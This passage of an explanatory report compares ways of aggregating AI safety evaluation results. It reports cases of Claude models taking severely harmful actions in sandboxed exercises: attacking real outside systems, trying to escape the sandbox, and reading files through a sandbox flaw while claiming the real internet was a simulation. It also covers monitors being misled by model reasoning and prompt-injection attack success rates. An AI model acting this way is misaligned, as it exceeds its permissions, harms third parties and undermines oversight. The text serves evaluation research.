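| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8, although the general audit had rated the two models equal. At a rate of 82%, two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

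The models rank differently in the second scenario. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every recreation, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.1 never tried, although it took severely harmful actions in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A third scenario imitated a real attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried out that attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Mythos 5's failure rates in the three scenarios, which sound quite similar, were 82%, 59% and zero.

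Anthropic cautions that the auditor actively tries to draw out harmful behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. It also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in practice, so the 82% is not a forecast for ordinary use. The models that did harm also described some part of the situation as fake, which was true. Anthropic based the exercise partly on Mythos 5's earlier behaviour, and Mythos 5 might have compared better with the other models in a scenario based on another model's failure.

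### Missing coverage and reliability weighting

Anthropic says that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Weighting therefore did not hide this failure, and no aggregation rule could have revealed it, because there was no result to weight.

Applied to the recreation, a 50% threshold like the one in OpenAI's bug bounty would keep the 82% for Mythos 5 and drop the 31% for Opus 5 and the 33% for Mythos 5.1. A plain average would almost hide the Mythos 5 result. If the exercise were one of 100 equally weighted scenarios and Mythos 5 matched Opus 4.8 on the other 99, their average failure rates would differ by 0.43 percentage points.

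Selecting items that agree with the overall score would be even worse. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the general audit, but worse in the capture-the-flag recreation. An evaluator who kept only the scenarios in which these five models ranked as they did in the audit would discard the recreation. Five models are too few to show a general pattern, and the more capable ones may have been better at carrying out harmful actions.

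One decision during development came closer to discounting a result because it was noisy. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a job. It left these tasks out of the second version because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable.

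It now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it used twelve scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8, and the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. A small difference in an average can come from a large difference in a few situations, even when it is statistically reasonable to treat the small difference as possible noise, as it was here. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the versions scenario by scenario.

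Even the targeted test would not have singled out Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse on it, averaging about 4.5 to 4.7, but took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag recreation. Testing for a suspected cause therefore can't replace testing the situation itself.

### Which details made the difference

Anthropic also tested which features of the situation mattered by taking transcripts of the original incidents, changing a detail just before a harmful step, and having the model continue from there many times.

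Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At one point in the transcript, the hints raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the next step towards the attack in about 45% of replays. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

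Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission instead. It already recognized that the company was real, and it continued to interact with the company's systems in 67% of replays with further proof and 69% without. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of that interaction was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. An evaluator who varied only the realism of the test could have concluded that the situation did not affect this model's behavior.

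The internal research model behaved differently when it had a way to quit. In every replay where Anthropic gave it a command for ending the exercise without penalty, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

These results suggest why such situations are hard to find by sampling. Suppose a failure requires an impossible task, an open connection, unclear limits and no way to stop. If each condition holds in one test in ten, independently of the others, all four will occur together in one test in 10,000 on average. An evaluator who deliberately combines them can create the situation in a single test.

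The length of a test can also determine whether a failure appears. The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 found the real company only after about 1,800 actions, so a test that stopped at 1,000 would have recorded no attack on an outsider. Anthropic is now adding runs that last thousands of turns to its evaluations, along with impossible tasks and settings with several agents.

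Averages can mislead in these experiments as well. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents with other models and recorded how often each declined to take the next harmful step. Opus 5 declined about 100%, 0% and 48% of the time, and Opus 4.8 about 80%, 25% and 48%. Their averages are close, at about 49% and 51%, but Opus 5 almost always took the harmful step in the second incident, which matters to a developer choosing between them for a similar task. Each replay covered a single turn and began with another model's actions, so the figures don't measure how either model would behave if it started the task itself.

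A failure can also depend on both context and chance. The internal research model originally stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original run alone would therefore have suggested better judgement than the model usually showed. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. More runs of the same item are useful here because the evaluator has already found the situation and wants to know how the model usually behaves in it.

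### When models recognize tests

If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the failures that occur regularly in use won't appear in the results. More runs can't reveal them, and neither can new items if the model recognizes those as well, so the scores would be highly reliable but wrong about how the model behaves in use.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many other recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test, and could often identify evaluations when asked. To check whether this affected the evaluation results, researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it less aware of being tested, and its behaviour didn't change dramatically. Anthropic concluded that test recognition was probably not hiding egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of setting it had tested. Those did not include the setting behind the incidents, and Anthropic's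 methods for measuring test recognition gave conflicting results.

In the incidents, the effect seems to have been the opposite. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation, and treated this as permission to continue. Anthropic found the same pattern in the recreation. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people or organizations as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

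Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. Even a model that behaves worse only in tests may be dangerous in use, because it can mistake reality for a test. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the internal research model examined whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified signs of reality in only about 1% of its actions, but separate copies shown the evidence one piece at a time classified 79% of it as coming from real systems.

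Not every model made this mistake, either. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and assumed it had permission, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Making tests more realistic would not have prevented those two failures. The configuration error doesn't fully explain the failures either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test, for which UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

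Anthropic suspects training contributes to the confusion, because many training environments really are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took a reckless or dishonest action and justified it by saying its surroundings were fake. These cases clustered in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. On certain tasks of this kind, the rate early in training was 0.65%, 26 times the overall rate.

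The model's stated beliefs can also mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when the monitor could read the reasoning, in which the model insisted that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize by basing them on real conversations, as deployment simulation does, but ordinary conversations seldom include a day-long hacking exercise with a broken target.

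### The best average and the highest risk

A model can improve on nearly every measure of alignment and still become more dangerous. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially all available measures. In the same document, it put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model seldom misbehaved, but its skill in cybersecurity could make its rare failures very serious. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said people used the model more autonomously than any earlier one and it was better at working around restrictions.

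Suppose a new model fails half as often as its predecessor, but people give it twice as much unsupervised work and each failure does five times as much damage. The expected harm rises fivefold, yet a score based only on the failure rate would improve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

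## Ways of combining results that keep rare, serious failures visible

The harm a model does depends on how often it fails and how severe the failures are. A failure rate leaves out severity, and the rules that include severity have other problems. The table applies several rules to behaviours A (rudeness) and B (deleting files) from the earlier example, counting a rude reply as one unit of harm and a deletion as 1,000.

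| Rule | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per run (plain mean) | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Prompts that fail at least once in 10 runs | 10% | 0.4% |
| Prompts that fail at least once in 100 runs | 10% | 1% |
| Expected harm per run | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm × single-run reliability | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Worst possible failure | 1 | 1,000 |

A is 180 times as prominent as B under the first rule, and B is 1,000 times as prominent as A under the last.

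### Means and weights

The plain mean is the fraction of runs that fail. It shows how often a typical request goes wrong, and a few runs per prompt are enough to estimate it well. The model in the example fails on 9.05% of runs. If its developer prevented every deletion, the figure would fall to 9.00%, which few readers would notice.

A mean also depends on the mix of items. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that permissive models score better on a benchmark when most of its requests are safe, and cautious models score better when most are unsafe. It recommends that evaluators who test items under several conditions report the worst-affected items as well as the average.

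Severity-weighted expected harm multiplies each behaviour's failure rate by its severity and adds up the results:

expected harm per run = Σ (failure rate × severity)

A million runs would produce about 90,000 rude replies and 500 deletions. If a rude reply has a severity of 1 and a deletion has a severity of 1,000, rude replies do 0.09 units of harm per run and deletions do 0.5, so deletions become the more important problem.

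That conclusion depends on the severity numbers. If a deletion is only 100 times as bad as a rude reply, B does 0.05 units of harm per run and A is more important again. The two are equal when a deletion is 180 times as bad. Evaluators who can't agree on a severity number can report this break-even point instead. It is easier to agree that deleting someone's files is more than 180 times as bad as being rude than to agree on exactly how much worse it is.

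A reliability-weighted mean multiplies each behaviour's term by its reliability, r, and divides by the total weight:

Σ (r × failure rate × severity) / Σ r

It can help rank models cheaply, but with one run per prompt it reverses the order of A and B again, even though a deletion counts 1,000 times as much. B's share of the total falls from 85% to 24%. More runs would reverse most of that drop, so a deletion's effect on the result depends on how much testing the evaluator has done.

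### Items that fail at least once

Evaluators can instead count the share of items that fail at least once in k runs. If item i has failure probability pᵢ and there are N items, the expected share is

(1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The share of requests that the model failed to refuse at least once shows how widely failures are spread, which a mean does not. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported that it refused 90.3% of the time. The roughly 59 failures in 610 runs could come from six requests that the model almost never refused, or from 59 requests that it failed to refuse once each. The share would be 10% in the first case and 97% in the second.

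The measure doesn't show how often each prompt fails, because a prompt that fails once in 100 runs counts the same as one that fails every time. It also rises with k even if the model doesn't change, as it did on AIR-Bench, so evaluators need to state k and compare models at the same k.

Someone who has run an item more often can still calculate the result for a smaller k. If an item failed c times in n runs, the chance that a random selection of k of those runs includes at least one failure is

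1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An item with five failures in 100 runs would show at least one failure in ten runs about 42% of the time. A developer who tests thoroughly can use this formula to compare its results with those of a developer who ran each item only ten times.

### The worst case

The simplest worst-case rule reports the most severe failure in any run. It suits failures that nobody would accept even once, because good behaviour elsewhere can't offset them. But it is even more sensitive to the amount of testing, so a developer could make a good score more likely by testing less. In the example, the chance of seeing a deletion is 40% with one run per prompt, 92% with five and 99.4% with ten.

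A gentler version averages the worst result for each item. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used it on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. They reworded or reframed each request, asked models to reconsider their answers, and embedded the request in a simulated workplace. They scored 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Using each item's lowest score instead of the average reduced the models' scores by about 15 to 37 points.

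Some models with the same average had very different worst cases:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Llama's answers evidently depended more on how the request was presented. An average would hide this from a developer choosing between the three.

Taking the minimum also makes scores more sensitive to mistakes in the test. A person who checked 96 of the altered requests judged that 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. If the errors are independent, about 42% of items have at least one faulty version among the three kinds checked. If a faulty version gets a bad answer, that answer sets the item's score, whereas an average would include it as one result among several. The index also averages the minima over many items, so one disastrous result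 still has little effect on the total.

### Attempts against scenarios

Reporting a mean rather than a count of items makes a large difference in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then let it attack newer ones 200 times in each scenario. It later trained a stronger attacker on the same scenarios. All the models in the table used extended reasoning. The probes are an added safeguard that looks for hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

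| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes, stronger attacker | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The attacker eventually succeeded in more than two thirds of the scenarios, but a reader who saw only the 2.68% might think Opus 5 was fairly secure. Together, the two figures also show that Opus 5 was more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would probably have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but it failed in 13 of them after 200 attempts each.

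The attempt rate matters more when an attacker gets only one try, and the scenario count matters more when the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and risk being detected if they try repeatedly, so it considers 200 attempts deliberately generous.

The scenario count can also hide improvements. Against the stronger attacker, probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but the scenario count stayed the same because the attacker still broke every scenario at least once.

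When failures are very rare, neither the per-attempt nor the per-scenario figure ranks models dependably. In 14 computer-use scenarios, two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better when counting successful attempts, but Opus 5 did better when counting the scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Anthropic says the difference in attempts is indistinguishable from noise.

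Anthropic also reports results at several numbers of attempts for the Gray Swan benchmark of fixed attacks. An attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 is 0.4% with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with 15. Against Fable 5.1, it is 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the rates would be 3.9% at ten attempts and 5.8% at 15. The slower rise again suggests that some situations are more vulnerable than others. A curve like this is more informative than either extreme because readers can choose the number of attempts that fits their situation.

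These figures describe Opus 5 together with an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers when a safety classifier blocks a request. Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the valid responses in the Opus 5 coding test with the original attacker. Opus 5's earlier results of 0.56% of attempts and 13 scenarios date from before Anthropic included this fallback. Any rule for combining results therefore needs a clear statement of which system produced them.

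### The mean of the worst tail

A compromise between the mean and the worst case is to average the harm over the worst few percent of results. Risk managers in finance call this conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With a 5% tail, evaluators sort all the runs by severity and average the harm over the worst 5%.

In the example, deletions make up 0.05% of runs and rude replies fill the rest of the worst 5%. The tail mean is

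(0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.0495 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ 11

Without deletions the tail mean would be 1, so B is now easy to see. The method needs severity scores, though. If the evaluator gave every failure a score of 1, the rude replies alone would fill the tail, and its mean would be 1 with or without B.

The tail mean depends on the width of the tail, rising from 11 to 51 if the evaluator averages only the worst 1% of runs instead of the worst 5%. It also varies widely between small tests. In a test of 1,000 runs, the worst 5% is 50 runs. There is a 60% chance that none of them is a deletion, which gives a tail mean of 1, while a single deletion raises it to 21.

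*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 models' answers to 901 prompts on sensitive social subjects. It scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and combined the four into a risk score that rises steeply when any of them is severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower average over the worst 5% of prompts (3.50 against 3.78).

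That difference is modest, and only these two of the 11 models change places, so the mean would have given nearly the same order. The paper's abstract describes more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but its main table shows no difference that large. Some neighbouring models' confidence intervals also overlapped, so the paper recommends sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them exactly.

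The researchers scored one answer per prompt, so their tail contains the worst prompts and can easily miss a prompt that rarely gets a bad answer. Angell and colleagues argue that evaluations must cover both the inputs that cause the most trouble and the rare outputs that a model gives to an ordinary input.

*SHARP* also has a useful way to combine judges. It gives the harshest judge extra influence:

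combined score = 0.2 × ln[(e^(x₁/0.2) + e^(x₂/0.2) + e^(x₃/0.2)) / 3]

If one judge gives an answer the maximum harm score of 1 and the other two give it 0, the majority vote is 0, the mean is 0.33 and this formula gives 0.78. A harm that only one judge recognizes therefore stays visible, but so does a false alarm. The formula is better for choosing what people should review than for estimating how often a model fails.

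### Upper confidence bounds

An evaluator who has seen no deletions in 1,000 runs can report the rule of three's 95% upper bound on the deletion rate, 0.3%, instead of zero. This makes it clear that the system may still delete files even though it didn't during testing.

However, an upper bound depends as much on the amount of testing as on the model. A second model that never deletes files would get the same bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs. Ranking behaviours by their upper bounds would put the least-tested ones at the top, which is sensible for planning further tests but a poor way to decide what to fix.

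More testing can lower the bound only so far. In the automated audit for the same system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Even if these were a random sample of real use, which they are not, a behaviour that never appeared could still occur as often as once in about 1,400 sessions. Anthropic says no feasible number of investigations could characterize some behaviours well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

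### Thresholds that no average can offset

A threshold can exclude a model regardless of its other scores. For example, a developer might release a model only if the upper bound on its deletion rate is below 0.05%, however polite it is. Abhishek and colleagues propose a similar rule that excludes any model whose tail risk is above a chosen limit, regardless of its mean. With a limit of 4, the rule would admit five of their 11 models.

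Strict thresholds also reject models that are safe enough. To get an upper bound of 0.05% with 6,000 runs, a model must have no failures. A model with a true rate of 0.01%, one-fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of failing at least once and being rejected. With 30,000 runs, the developer can allow up to eight failures and keep the bound below the limit. The same model would then pass more than 99% of the time.

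More thresholds mean more false alarms. If a developer sets limits for 50 behaviours and an acceptable model has a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding each one, the model has a 92% chance of exceeding at least one, assuming the tests are independent. Judges' mistakes add to the problem, so a threshold should count failures that reviewers have confirmed rather than raw flags. When a model exceeds a limit, the developer can also rerun the test on fresh items, provided it decides in advance how many reruns to allow. Otherwise it could keep testing until the model passed.

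Wrongly releasing a model could lead to hundreds of deletions, which is worse than the delay and further testing caused by wrongly blocking it. This justifies accepting more false alarms for severe behaviours than for mild ones.

### Scoring severity separately

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents. An average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, so they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score is

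1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists compliance and violation severity in separate columns for 15 agents, which shows differences in severity that the combined safety score hides. The agents ranked first and fourth have safety scores of 0.99 and 0.98, but the average severity of their violations is 0.25 and 0.50 on a scale up to 1. These averages probably come from few violations, since both agents complied with the rules on at least 97% of tasks.

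The severity weights run only from 0.25 to 1, so the worst violation counts just four times as much as a minor one, which limits what the combined score can show. If rudeness is low severity and deletion is high, the model in the example gets a safety score of 0.9770, compared with 0.9775 without the deletions. Scoring severity separately is therefore not enough if the scale is too narrow. The researchers also report the number of violations at each severity level, which would reveal the deletions.

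Judges often disagree about severity. In *SHARP*, Abhishek and colleagues measured whether pairs of AI judges put answers in the same order of severity. The correlations averaged between 0.46 and 0.70, depending on the judges and the kind of harm. Ignoring ties, two judges agreed on which of two answers was worse about 73% to 85% of the time. The ranking of models was much steadier, and removing any one judge reversed the order of at most three of the 55 pairs of models. Severity scores may therefore be good enough to compare models that differ a lot, even when the score for a single answer is doubtful.

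A severity rating is easier to check when it comes with reasons. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox and read files it should not have been able to reach, in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity because the model did not hide what it did, changed nothing outside the test, used no hacking techniques and did not seem to be looking for vulnerabilities. The rating did not depend on how rare the event was. The tester considered it a borderline case rather than a severe breach. Anthropic has an interest in a low rating, but because it gave its reasons, others can dispute specific points.

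### How aviation sets limits

Aviation has long set reliability targets according to how serious a failure's consequences would be. Aircraft systems must meet the target for each category of consequence before they enter service, as Princeton University explains in its comment to NIST. For catastrophic failures, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. A system that misses that target can't make up for it with smooth flights or a good record on minor faults.

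This is the same idea as a threshold that no average can offset, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. If an AI developer set a limit of one unauthorized deletion in 100,000 runs, behaviour B would occur at 50 times that limit. Rudeness might have a much looser limit or none.

The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to proving that a failure is rare. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one per billion flight hours through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from components' failure rates and the ways they can fail together. AI developers have no comparable list of a language model's parts and their failure rates, so they depend more on behavioural tests, safeguards outside the model and monitoring after release.

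Aviation also collects information about failures once aircraft are in use. The Princeton researchers credit the US system of anonymous incident reports with enormous safety gains and recommend a similar system for AI. Such reports can reveal failures that no test covered, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often people used the system and how many incidents went unreported.

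### A reporting format

The format below combines these methods but is not an established standard. It uses severity to decide which behaviours get attention first, and reliability to set the width of the error bars and identify what kind of further testing would help.

Reliability matters for error bars because repeated runs of the same prompt are partly redundant. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate on other prompts like the ones in the test. If r is the reliability of a single run and each prompt has k runs, the results are worth about as much as this number of independent runs, each on a new prompt:

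effective runs = total runs / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts give 10,000 runs, equivalent to about 1,100 independent runs for A (r = 0.89) and 6,900 for B (r = 0.05). A is the more consistent behaviour, so once one run on a prompt has produced rudeness, the other nine add little information.

The table shows a report on the example model, including a third behaviour, C, that never appeared in the test. The severities and limits are invented. The number of deletions and the number of prompts with deletions are typical of what this test would find.

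| | A: rudeness | B: deleting files | C: sending private files to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Confirmed failures in 10,000 runs | 900 | 5 | 0 |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Failure rate (95% interval) | 9% (7.3% to 10.7%) | 0.05% (0.01% to 0.14%) | 0% (upper bound 0.03% to 0.3%) |
| Expected harm per run | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.1 to 1.4 | 0 to 30 |
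| Limit | none | 1 in 100,000 runs | 1 in 1,000,000 runs |
| Result | report the rate | over the limit | not yet known |

C has two possible upper bounds because the evaluator can't estimate the reliability of a behaviour that never occurred. If C occurs purely by chance, all 10,000 runs count and the bound is 0.03%. If it depends entirely on the prompt, only the 1,000 different prompts count and the bound is 0.3%. An evaluator who doesn't know which is true should report the higher bound.

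The next steps follow from the severity and the source of the uncertainty:

- For C, the evaluator should test new prompts, especially in situations where a leak would be possible. More runs of the old prompts would help only if the failure is partly chance.
- For B, the developer should find the cause and then rerun the four known prompts 100 times each. If a fix has not worked, those 400 runs should produce about 20 deletions. Showing that the overall rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 further runs on new prompts without a deletion.
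- For A, going from ten runs per prompt to 100 would narrow the error bar by less than 1%. If anyone needs a more precise figure, they should add prompts.

The headline would then contain three statements and no overall score. The model was rude on about 9% of runs. It deleted files without permission five times in 10,000 runs, which is over the limit. It never sent private files to strangers during the test, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.3%.

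Readers who give a deletion a different severity can recalculate its importance. On these results, B does more harm than A if a deletion is more than 180 times as bad as a rude reply, though given the error bar on B's rate, that break-even point could be anywhere from about 65 to 800. The limits are harder to recalculate after the fact, because a developer who has seen the results could choose limits that its model meets. Someone other than the team that trained the model should therefore set the severities and limits before testing begins.
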